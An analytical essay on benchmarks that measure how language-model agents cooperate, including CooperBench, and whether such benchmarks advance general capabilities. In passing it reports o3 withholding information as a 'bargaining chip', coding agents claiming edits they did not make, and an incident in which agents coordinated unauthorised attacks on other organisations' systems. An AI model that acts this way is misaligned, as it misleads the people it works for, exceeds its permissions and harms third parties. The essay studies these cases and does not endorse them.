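The best-known evidence that cooperation is separate from general ability comes from only eight models. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ten copies of a model work for an imaginary company over 20 rounds. The agents start with different pieces of information from a total of 100, and each always has two tasks that require four particular pieces. A public directory lists which agents hold each piece. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks without limit. Sending costs nothing, and the sender keeps its own copy, but only the agent that submits a task earns revenue from it. Every agent is instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

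The best policy is therefore simple. An agent should ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for and submit each task as soon as it can. A program that does this completes about 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models, completed 79 per cent of that number.

The correlation between the Arena rating and performance, r = 0.16, is very uncertain with so few models. The usual way to calculate a 95 per cent interval is to convert r to a quantity whose errors are roughly normal,

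z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3),

and convert the ends of the interval back. Here z is 0.161 and the standard error is 1/√5 = 0.447, so z could lie anywhere from −0.715 to 1.038. In terms of r, the interval runs from −0.61 to 0.78. The study therefore cannot exclude a link about as strong as the one Ren and colleagues found for MT-Bench, or a fairly strong negative one. To bring the upper end below 0.40, the level under which they call a correlation low, a study that also found 0.16 would need about 59 models.

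Even this interval is probably too narrow, because four of the eight models come from OpenAI and two from Google, so they are not independent. The Arena rating also measures general ability imperfectly, and measurement error tends to weaken correlations.

The evidence for a difference between o3-mini and the more capable o3 is stronger than the evidence for the correlation. Over five runs each, o3 averaged 34 tasks and o3-mini 103, a gap far larger than the variation between runs. To find out why models did badly, the researchers automated half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software requested every missing piece, and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table gives each score as a percentage of the best possible result.

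| Model | Normal | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

o3 did almost perfectly when software supplied the replies, so it was able to do the work. When copies of o3 worked together, however, they did not give one another what they needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but often failed to ask for the right pieces or submit its tasks. A low total can therefore result from an able model not sharing or from a model that shares making mistakes, and a mix of these cases hides any link between ability and performance.

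The researchers also read the private notes that the agents wrote before acting. In 39.3 per cent of its notes, o3 used language about withholding or leverage, and it described one piece of information as a "great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never used such language. When the researchers paid agents a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information they sent, o3's output rose from 34 to 100 tasks, with no change to the model.

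The case is less clear for o3-mini. Its performance fell from 50 to 17 per cent when software took over the requests, which the researchers interpret as a refusal to share. But under normal conditions it had answered 95 per cent of requests, and only 0.1 per cent of its notes contained language suggesting that it was withholding information. The software asked every holder of every missing piece in every round, so the number of messages may have caused the drop.

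### Thirty-eight games

Affonso tested 25 models on 38 standard games, including auctions, bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma. A model's cooperation rate was more closely related to which company made it than to its size or reasoning ability. This looks like strong evidence against using cooperation scores to measure general ability, at least for games that test whether a model is inclined to cooperate.

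The coordination scores are less informative because they vary so little that small chance differences can decide the ranking. A weak correlation with general ability might mean only that the games were too easy to separate the models. The coordination group also includes matching pennies, a game of pure conflict in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ.

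The cooperation rates show some signs of a link with ability among models from the same company. Anthropic's two small Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, and its four larger models about 70 per cent. Affonso suggests that larger models cooperate more within a generation. That would also fit the gap between GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's smaller models.

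However, the large and small models faced different opponents. Sixteen models, mostly small, played one another as well as simple fixed strategies such as always defecting. The nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once per combination. This difference affects cooperation rates because many models reciprocate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its opponent defected. Its overall rate would be high against cooperators and low against defectors, even if its strategy stayed the same.

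More foresight can also lower a cooperation rate. The players know that the game lasts ten rounds, so a model that looks ahead can see that nobody can punish a defection in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in the first round, stayed above 54 per cent through the ninth and dropped to zero in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the last round. Affonso interprets Claude's result as a commitment to cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that the model may not have applied the reasoning that leads to defection.

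### Separate scores for teamwork and ordinary progress

A test can better distinguish cooperation from general ability if it scores each one separately within the same game. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) introduces such a test, called ALEM. Three agents explore a survival world, gather materials, craft tools, build and fight. They earn a base score for ordinary progress and a coordination score for achievements that take teamwork. Some of these achievements require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step. Others are handovers, in which one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a short time. The game varies which targets need teamwork, and what kind they need, between episodes, so agents can't rely on a memorised pattern.

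Each agent has a speciality. On the Hard setting, a specialist always succeeds at its own kind of work, while other agents succeed at it only one time in ten. The Hard setting also has more jobs that need the whole team and allows less time for a handover.

The table shows selected Hard results as percentages of the maximum reward in each category. Each language-model team consists of three copies of one model. The trained agents used the best of four multi-agent reinforcement learning methods, one of which was MAPPO. Three of the researchers also played one two-hour session.

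| Team | Base tasks | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Agents trained for a billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Three researchers | 24.4 | 18.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the trained agents without any practice, whereas GPT-5.4 did far worse on coordination. Their base scores are close enough for the difference to be chance (95 per cent intervals of 11.2 to 16.6 and 8.0 to 15.3), but their coordination scores clearly differ (13.5 to 21.5 and 2.0 to 6.6). This fourfold difference in coordination between models of similar ability is good evidence that a coordination score measures something besides general skill. GPT-5.4 doesn't seem to have been unwilling to help, and may have had more trouble with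 timing. It made more trades with its teammates than any other model, 48.9 per evaluation compared with 29.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it revived fallen teammates half as often.

In Tessera and colleagues' full set of 13 language models, the base and coordination scores on Hard have a correlation of 0.71 (95 per cent interval 0.26 to 0.91), although they conclude that coordination is a bottleneck distinct from single-agent ability. The rank correlation is 0.67, almost exactly the average that Ren and colleagues found between two ordinary capability tests, and close to the median of 0.68 that Epoch AI reports for benchmarks from different categories.

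These findings are compatible, because a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation unexplained. The correlation also depends heavily on individual models, rising to 0.94 without GPT-5.4 and falling to 0.45 without Gemini 3.1 Pro. It probably overstates the link with general ability too, since both scores come from the same episodes. A team that survives longer or understands the prompt better has more opportunities to earn both kinds of reward.

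Experiments that limited a model's reasoning or communication help explain the pattern. When Tessera and colleagues reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning to the lowest setting, its coordination score fell from 17.5 to 9.7 and its base score from 13.8 to 10.3. Both scores also fell for Gemma 4 31B. When they stopped the agents from sending messages, Gemini's coordination score fell to 5.3, but its base score fell only to 11.6. Gemma's coordination score fell from 8.8 to 3.8, while its base score rose slightly. Reasoning contributes to both kinds of score, so better reasoning can raise them together. Communication contributes mainly to coordination, so a model that communicates poorly can coordinate much worse than its other abilities would predict.

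The coordination score also depends on the partner. In six teams that mixed different models, coordination was 3.3 points lower on average than when the same models played with copies of themselves, while the base score was 1.1 points higher. A capable model therefore won't necessarily score as well on coordination with new partners.

*Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (2025) examines 41 models with 0.5 to 235 billion parameters and concludes that single-agent ability is not enough to produce multi-agent ability. Single-agent ability may still help, so cooperation scores could correlate with general ability even if this conclusion is right.

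*AgentWorld* reaches a similar conclusion from 100 tasks in an online role-playing world. In one task, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge weapons. Teams have 3 to 20 agents with different skills, who learn each other's plans only through messages. Of the four main models, Gemini 3 Flash completed the most tasks (52 per cent) and DeepSeek R1-70B the fewest (20 per cent). The researchers then varied the conditions for Gemini 3 Flash.

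| Condition | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7 |
| Plan written by people, no messages | 17.6 |
| No messages | 22.9 |
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6 |
| Normal team | 52.0 |
| One coordinator sees all messages | 60.0 |

Exchanging messages more than doubled the success rate. A plan didn't make up for the lack of messages, apparently because agents that couldn't communicate couldn't repair the plan when something went wrong. But even with a coordinator that saw every message, the team failed at 40 per cent of the tasks. The researchers attribute much of this failure to problems with long-range planning and resource allocation, which a single agent also has to do. The single-agent result is harder to interpret because each agent takes one action per round, so a single agent probably had far fewer actions available than a team.

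*AgentWorld* describes collaboration as distinct from single-agent reasoning, but does not compare its scores with general tests. Its four models would be too few for such a comparison. With a correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −0.89 to 0.99. The models' ranking is also uncertain. On a second set of 100 tasks, which a language model wrote by varying the first set, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash 24 per cent.

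### Ability to coordinate and willingness to help

In Hanabi, models that reason at length clearly outscored the others, which seems to conflict with o3's poor result in the sharing task. But the two tests are difficult in different ways. A Hanabi player has to work out what its teammates know and what a hint implies, and it has nothing to bargain with, so its score is limited mainly by its ability. In the sharing task, the right policy is simple, so once a model is competent enough to follow it, the score depends on whether it sends what others ask for. The prisoner's dilemma requires even less ability, because any model that can follow the rules can choose to cooperate. ALEM and *AgentWorld* are closer to Hanabi, since a willing team can still fail to plan or to be in the right place at the right time.

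Safety tests outside cooperation research show a similar split. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the combined MMLU and GPQA score correlated at 0.60 with success at long retail tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents take dangerous options, finds a correlation of about 0.10 between its safety score and the Arena rating.

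Measuring cooperation is therefore a weak way to advance general capabilities when a benchmark tests willingness to cooperate, and a moderately strong way when it tests the ability to cooperate. In the sharing task, a developer can raise the score more easily than by building a more capable model. Three short instructions that spelled out the best policy raised GPT-5-mini's output from 79 to 157 tasks. In Hanabi or ALEM, a model with stronger reasoning is likely to score higher even if nobody has worked on its cooperation.

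A test can also move from one group to the other as models change. If every developer trained its models to share freely, the remaining differences in the sharing task would come from competence. With automatic replies, results ranged widely, from 14 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini to 95 per cent for GPT-5-mini. A benchmark that correlates weakly with general ability today might therefore correlate strongly once developers have trained their models to share.

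### Why a low correlation does not exclude transfer

Suppose developers train all five models in the invented example on the sharing task, and each gains 20 points on that task and 5 points in both maths and coding. Training on cooperation has made every model more capable. But because all the models improved by the same amount, their rankings don't change and the correlation is still −0.1. The correlation cannot reveal this transfer, because it compares different models and transfer is a change within one model.

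A high correlation is no better as evidence of transfer. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the single component that dominates benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce nearly the same scores. In a contingent world, the coordination and base scores in ALEM could rise together only because the companies that spend most on one skill also spend most on the other.

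Epoch AI finds weak evidence for the contingent view in the variation that remains after removing the first component. The second component mostly separates Claude models, which do well at computer use and other agentic tasks, from models that are better at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern would not exist if Anthropic's work on agents had improved all abilities equally, but the component is only borderline statistically significant.

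If cooperation scores correlate only weakly with general ability, training for cooperation may matter even more, because developers can't rely on a larger or better-reasoning model to raise the score. Training that rewards sharing would mostly change what the model tends to do. But training on long joint projects, in which agents make plans, exchange messages and correct mistakes, could plausibly also help an agent that works alone.

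## CooperBench: coding agents working in pairs

Researchers at Stanford University and the software company SAP published *CooperBench* in January 2026. It is the closest of the nine cases to commercial work. Two coding agents each add a feature to the same repository, and the benchmark tests whether both features work once the changes are combined. For comparison, the researchers also had a single agent add both features.

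### How the tasks work

The 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. The researchers started from real changes to these libraries and invented related features that would touch the same code. They sorted the resulting 199 features into 34 pools. Any two features from a pool make a task, so a pool of six gives 15 tasks. For each pool, the researchers wrote one solution that includes every feature and passes every test, which shows that the features are compatible. But they chose features likely to conflict, and the solutions they wrote for individual features conflict in 77.3 per cent of the tasks.

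Each agent has its own copy of the repository and sees only its own assignment. It can message its partner at any time but cannot look at the partner's code. Git, the standard tool for tracking and combining code changes, merges their work when both agents have finished. It reports a conflict if both agents changed the same block of lines. The evaluation software repairs simple conflicts, then runs both features' tests on the merged code. The pair succeeds only if every test passes.

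### One task from start to finish

Jinja is a Python library for filling in page templates. Its `groupby` filter groups the items in a list, such as users by city. In one task, the first agent had to add a `case_sensitive` option, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. The default had to be False, so that they count as the same unless the user asks otherwise. The second agent had to add `reverse`, which lists the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the same function's list of parameters, so two separate edits would conflict.

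The agents exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words. The first agent announced that it would edit lines 1161 to 1230, and the second offered to wait. The first then told its partner to put `reverse` immediately after `case_sensitive`. But the first agent had added `case_sensitive` only to its own copy of the code, so the second agent added both options and reported that `case_sensitive` was True by default. The first agent had said earlier that the default should be False, but neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the pair failed.

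The researchers conclude that the agents agreed on where to edit but not on what the code should do, and that a single message confirming the default would have prevented the failure. Their prompt may have contributed, because it repeatedly instructed agents to avoid conflicts by giving exact file paths and line numbers but included little about agreeing on how the code should behave.

### Pairs against a single agent

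The table shows how many of the 652 tasks each model completed. The last column divides the pairs' successes by the single agent's.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Pairs as a share of solo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 55 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 39 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 62 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 73 |

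The researchers report that the two leading models succeeded about 25 per cent of the time in pairs, roughly half the solo rate. They call this the "curse of coordination". The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a small experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 30.0 per cent with four.

The two-agent column ranks the five models in the same order as the solo column. Unrelated scores would match this way only one time in 120, although MiniMax-M2 and Qwen3-Coder were almost level in pairs. The measurement route therefore applies to the raw pair score, because a better programmer usually gets a better one. The last column does not follow the solo ranking. MiniMax-M2 was a much better programmer than Qwen3-Coder but lost far more by working in a pair. That column is a better measure of teamwork, though very weak models can look good on it because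 they have little to lose.

A revised version of *CooperBench*, for a conference in October 2026, adds two comparisons that make programming difficulty an unlikely explanation for the loss. Pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved about three in ten. On tasks where each agent could complete its own feature alone, the best models still failed about half the time when working in pairs.

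Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but these did not significantly raise any model's success rate, partly because the scoring software repaired some merge conflicts automatically. With an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5 pairs passed 20.4 per cent of tasks when they could send messages and 13.9 per cent when they could not. After the automatic repairs, both figures were 27.9 per cent. Much of the messages' benefit came from preventing conflicts that the software would have fixed anyway. GPT-5's messages would have helped in a workplace without such repairs. MiniMax-M2 and Qwen3-Coder gained nothing from messages even before the repairs.

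### Which failures a better programmer would avoid

The researchers read the records of 50 failed runs and sorted the causes into three groups:

- Wrong expectations of the partner (42 per cent). One agent has clearly explained what it is doing, but the other proceeds as if that work did not exist.
- Broken commitments (32 per cent). An agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done, but the merged code had no such check.
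- Poor communication (26 per cent). One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

These shares describe breakdowns between agents and don't show how many failures were plain programming errors. In a separate, larger labelling exercise, the researchers counted a failure as a coordination failure only if the conversation contained evidence of one.

Broken commitments are the failures most related to the skills an agent needs when working alone. An agent that says it has added two parameters when it has added only one would also mislead a user if it had no partner, and training it to check its work would help in both settings. But some of these cases are ambiguous, because a change can exist in an agent's own copy and get lost in the merge.

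Unanswered questions overlap less with the problems of working alone. A solo agent must also respond to its user, but it rarely has to decide which details of its work someone else needs to know. Wrong expectations are the most specific to teamwork, because a solo agent can read all the code it is building on and never has to track changes it cannot see. Wrong expectations were also the largest group, so much of the loss would probably remain even if models became better programmers.

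The researchers suspect that ordinary training makes this problem worse by teaching models to distrust claims they can't verify. That distrust is sensible with users who may be trying to mislead them, but it leaves an agent unable to rely on a partner whose code it can't see. Training agents to be more trusting could make them easier to mislead, so the researchers prefer to make claims easy to check, for example by having an agent include in its message the exact line of code it wrote.

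### Scores with newer models

In May 2026, the CooperBench project (2026) published results for GPT-5.5 on nearly all the benchmark's tasks. The pairs could now use Git to fetch each other's changes. The project also tried teams in which one agent led, combined both agents' work and tested the result.

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal agents with Git | 329 of 645 (51%) | 3 min 26 s |
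| One agent | 362 of 652 (56%) | 3 min 50 s |
| Lead and member, full procedure | 390 of 636 (61%) | 4 min 23 s |
| Lead and member, simplified procedure | 403 of 651 (62%) | 4 min 6 s |

The solo score was about 7 points higher than GPT-5's, and the pair score was 23 points higher. The remaining gap of 4.5 points between the two has a standard error of 2.8, so it could be chance. The apparent large improvement in teamwork may not be due to the model alone, because the agents also ran in different software and could see each other's code through Git, which GPT-5's pairs could not. On a sample of 50 tasks in a simpler agent program, CooperBench (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 scored 56 per cent as a single agent and 42 per cent in pairs with Git. The lead-and-member team scored 58 per cent, only one task more than the single agent.

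With Git, the agents also failed in a new way. In nearly a third of the pairs, both agents submitted identical code, which the project attributes to each agent copying the other's work until only one feature was left. Most failed runs, with or without a lead, ended with merged code that would not run.

*Relic* (2026) reports the highest score, 79.1 per cent, for a system that organises two agents without a permanent lead. It excludes 183 of the 652 tasks as broken, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. On the same 469 tasks, ordinary pairs with Git passed 59.1 per cent and the simplified lead-and-member team 74.4 per cent. A smaller test with Claude Opus 4.6 is more informative because every arrangement used the same model. Out of 47 tasks, one agent passed 26, an ordinary pair 13 and a Relic pair 28. Ordinary pairing therefore still halved the number of tasks passed, even with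 a model newer than those in the January study, and better organisation removed that loss. But the Relic pair's lead of two tasks over the single agent could easily be due to chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) retracts one of its own findings because a second run of the same experiment failed to support it, which is a reason for caution about such differences.

### Training on the tasks

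The January paper suggests that rewarding success in training could make the good teamwork it occasionally recorded more reliable. In *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the researchers again recommend training that rewards coordination. The material is easy to get through Harbor, a public registry of tasks for agents, which offers all of *CooperBench* ready to run with one command. The project has also published full records of its GPT-5.5 runs.

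Even so, no one is known to have trained a model on these tasks and then tested it elsewhere. Related work comes close. *CoRe-Code* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the planner in a team of coding agents, and finds that the planner contributes more to the team as training progresses in all three models tested. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) introduces another two-agent coding benchmark, ParallACT, and proposes using it to train agents to negotiate who edits what.

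If somebody does train on *CooperBench*, the gains are more likely to carry over to other tasks than gains from any of the games, because the reward depends on working code and the training would teach programming along with teamwork. But the carryover may be small. The benchmark has only 199 distinct features, and the average one changes about 52 lines, which is very little practice for a model already trained heavily on code.

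The closest thing to training so far is CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), which kept GPT-5.5 fixed and repeatedly revised the software around it, using *CooperBench* tasks to decide which revisions to keep. The agents worked one after the other, with the second starting from the first one's finished code. The second agent often broke the first one's feature, so the project had the first agent write a small test of its feature, which the second had to keep passing. On 14 tasks where this kind of breakage was common, successes rose from 5 to 8. On two other sets of tasks, where there was little or no such breakage, successes fell by one in each set. Versions in which the agents worked at the same time passed only 2 or 3 of the 14 tasks, while a single agent passed 5.

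This only weakly supports the method route. Programmers have long written tests to check that new work doesn't break old work, and a solo agent can do the same. After a dozen rounds of revision, the project concluded that the main limit was the agent's own ability, so anyone seeking a higher score would go back to improving the agent.

There is a little more evidence for the effort route. *CooperBench* had SAP's support from the start, and within a year other groups were building systems and tests around the same problem. But no AI company is known to have reported a *CooperBench* score when releasing a model, although one could have gone unnoticed in a long technical document. OpenAI used Terminal-Bench 2.1, an ordinary coding benchmark, to advertise the multi-agent mode of GPT-5.6 Sol. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores of 91.9 for the multi-agent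 mode and 88.8 for the model alone.

### What better teamwork would be worth

An improvement in cooperation alone may count as a general gain in programming, even if the model learns nothing else, whereas in Hanabi or Overcooked it is useful only in the game. Software is part of almost every industry and of AI research itself, so a company whose agents could share a large project without breaking one another's work would have a more capable system, regardless of each agent's mathematics score.

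The solo results are the main objection. If training had closed GPT-5's entire gap, its pairs would have completed 315 tasks instead of 183, but a single agent already completed 315. Pairs also saved little time. GPT-5.5 pairs finished 24 seconds sooner than the single agent, which was running on busier machines, and they passed fewer tasks. The teams that passed more tasks than the single agent took longer.

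Teamwork is worth more on projects that are too large or too urgent for one agent, but *CooperBench* can't show how much a team would help with them, because its features are small and deliberately overlap. There is some evidence that teams help with larger jobs. When the AI company Cohere had agents rebuild whole programs, a team scored 61.8 per cent and a single agent 52.1, according to @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？*, though its teams cost four to seven times as much. But a developer may get such gains without teaching agents to negotiate. In *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), software that gave closely connected files to the same agent raised the pass rate from 56.8 to 68.1 per cent, while a team of Claude agents that organised itself scored 54.1.

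A single agent also can't replace several when the agents answer to different people. Two companies connecting their products may each insist on using their own agent and keeping most of their code private, so no single agent can do the whole job and no common manager can divide it. These agents need the skills *CooperBench* tests, such as stating what they have changed and keeping their agreements. Better cooperation of this kind would be commercially valuable, and safety researchers want it too.

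## What industry would have built anyway

Companies have commercial reasons to build agents that work well together, so a cooperation benchmark may have little counterfactual impact even if it could advance general capabilities by all four routes. That impact can be expressed as how much sooner AI agents reach a given level of general capability because the benchmark exists.

### A formula for the time brought forward

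A simple estimate multiplies three terms:

time brought forward = S × b × u.

S is the speed-up from the benchmark's whole line of research, such as training language-model agents to work in teams. If developers reach a given level of capability in 22 months with that research and would have needed 24 without it, S is two months. The benchmark's share of that speed-up is b, and u is the chance that nobody else would have supplied an equivalent in time.

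Nobody has measured these terms for a cooperation benchmark, so every number in the table is hypothetical. In the first row, 60 days × 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.6 days, or about 14 hours.

| Hypothetical case | S | b | u | Time brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2 months | 10% | 10% | 0.6 days |
| More valuable line of work | 6 months | 10% | 10% | 1.8 days |
| Benchmark central to the work | 2 months | 50% | 10% | 3 days |
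| Substitute less likely | 2 months | 10% | 50% | 3 days |
| All three changes together | 6 months | 50% | 50% | 45 days |
| Minor academic game | 2 weeks | 2% | 5% | 20 minutes |

The 45-day case is less likely than the separate changes suggest, because the terms are related. A line of work that saves six months is very valuable to an AI company, so others will probably pursue it and u will fall. A very large effect requires valuable work that industry has overlooked. For reasoning models, for example, S was probably very large, but Hanabi's b and u were both small because OpenAI had started its own work on reasoning before Brown arrived from game research.

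The formula also underestimates the saving when a substitute would come late, because it treats substitutes as either arriving in time or not at all. In the starting example, the benchmark saves S × b = 6 days if no substitute arrives. If there is a 10 per cent chance of that and a 90 per cent chance that someone else would have published an equivalent one day later, the expected saving is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 days, more than twice the original estimate.

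A funder who supports a whole field should estimate the field's share of any speed-up, not one benchmark's. If cooperation research provided half of a two-month speed-up, and there was a 20 per cent chance that nobody else would have done the work, the expected speed-up from funding it would be 6 days. Adding up separate estimates for dozens of benchmarks could give a much larger total, but only by counting the same speed-up several times.

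The third term creates a difficulty for safety funders. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks of each research area, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?", and prioritizes improvements that would be unlikely without its support. Neglected work has a high u, which increases both its benefits and its side effects. A funder therefore can't value a benchmark because it is neglected and also call it harmless on the grounds that industry would have built it anyway. Both claims can hold only if they concern different parts of the work. For example, the neglected part might improve cooperation between agents with different owners, while companies already pursue the part that adds general capability.

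### The targets companies already had

Developers of general agents have many benchmarks to target. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a code repository and a description of a real problem, and its changes must pass tests. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, including system administration, security and model training. OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate a desktop computer through its graphical interface.

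In its February 2026 report, Kimi Team gave K2.5's scores as 76.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, 50.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 63.3 on OSWorld-Verified, and listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9, 59.3 and 66.3. GPT-5.6 Sol has since reportedly scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 without its multi-agent mode. The two versions of Terminal-Bench are not strictly comparable, but the result shows how quickly developers raise scores on such benchmarks.

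In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it no longer considered SWE-bench Verified a useful measure of coding ability. The audit behind this decision, covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

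Kimi Team evaluated K2.5 on more than 40 benchmarks, covering mathematics, programming, web search, images, video and computer use. None is a cooperation benchmark. This is evidence against the effort route for one developer at one time, though Kimi Team could have used a cooperation benchmark internally without reporting it.

The same report shows that ordinary commercial training can also improve abilities it doesn't target. After reinforcement learning on image tasks, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a text-only test of knowledge, rose from 84.7 to 86.4 per cent, and its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 84.3 to 86.4. These gains are slightly larger than the average gain of 1.4 points that Yuan and colleagues got from training a much smaller model on Mini Hanabi, though the models and tests differ too much for a close comparison. A developer that skips cooperative games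 will use the computation for something else, which may improve general ability just as much. S should therefore count only the advantage of cooperative games over that alternative.

Reinforcement learning also needs a large supply of tasks that software can score. Developers build many of these tasks themselves and buy others from specialist firms. Kimi Team grouped its training tasks by ability (knowledge, reasoning, coding and acting as an agent) and used fixed rules to reward the model wherever software could check a solution. A public cooperation benchmark adds a few hundred tasks to this supply, which matter only if a model learns something from them that it wouldn't learn from the rest.

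### Teams of agents built for products

Companies have also taught agents to work in teams without guidance from cooperation benchmarks. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the system behind Claude's Research feature. A lead agent plans the research and creates other agents, usually three to five at a time, which search in parallel and report back. When Anthropic asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while a single agent searched them one by one and failed.

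Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system had some of the same weaknesses that cooperation benchmarks reveal. The lead agent created 50 helpers for simple questions, and agents distracted one another with constant updates. In one case, two agents both investigated current supply chains while a third researched the car industry's 2021 chip shortage. Anthropic addressed these problems mainly through better instructions. It prompted the lead agent to give each helper an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The prompt also specified how many agents to use, from one for simple fact-finding to more than ten for complex research.

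To test such changes, Anthropic started with about 20 questions that resembled its users' requests. It also used an internal research test and analysed results on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web. These tests measure whether the team of agents gets the right answer. Anthropic did not need a separate measure of cooperation to see that duplicated work was a problem.

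At least one leading developer knew that agents coordinated poorly before *CooperBench* measured how much worse coding agents perform in pairs than alone. Seven months earlier, in June 2025, Anthropic wrote that language-model agents were not yet good at coordinating with and delegating to other agents in real time, and that most coding tasks offered fewer opportunities for parallel work than research did. *CooperBench* added figures, a method and a public comparison.

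Moonshot went further by training the skill of dividing up work. Its K2.5 model can direct up to 100 sub-agents making 1,500 tool calls between them, according to Kimi Team's announcement. In training, the orchestrator receives the reward

λ₁ · (reward for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ · (share of sub-tasks finished) + (quality of the final result).

The first part counters the orchestrator's tendency to do everything itself. On its own, that part would encourage the orchestrator to create many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards the orchestrator when its sub-agents finish their assigned work. Kimi Team gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depends only on the result.

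The training also limits how long the team may take. Each stage's length is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If three sub-agents take 5, 8 and 20 steps and the orchestrator takes one, the stage's length is 1 + 20 = 21 steps. If the orchestrator had divided the same 33 steps of work equally, the length would have been 1 + 11 = 12. The orchestrator therefore learns to balance the load, and creating more sub-agents doesn't help unless it shortens the longest job.

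Moonshot wrote its own practice tasks for this training. Some required searching many independent sources, and others required following several lines of reasoning before combining them. The company also included long documents and large downloads, which resemble its users' work. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel, but the tasks were hard to finish within the limits without doing so. Moonshot's own tasks therefore did what a cooperation benchmark might have done.

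*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) reports that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and that developers now train some leading models explicitly to delegate. It also describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents set up a message board, shared what they had learned about security weaknesses and coordinated unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems. Those agents were already coordinating outside any cooperation test, whatever taught them to do so.

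These examples make a low u plausible for cooperation in which a single company owns all the agents and a lead agent can assign the work. They provide much less evidence about agents that have to deal with one another as equals. In Anthropic's 2025 system, the helpers could not coordinate with one another, and K2.5's sub-agents did not learn during the orchestrator's training.

### How much a team adds

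The size of S depends on whether teams accomplish more than single agents. Anthropic reported that a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 helpers, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on its internal research test. The team also used far more computation, so cooperation may not explain the whole gain. In Anthropic's data, single agents used about 4 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, and teams used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance.

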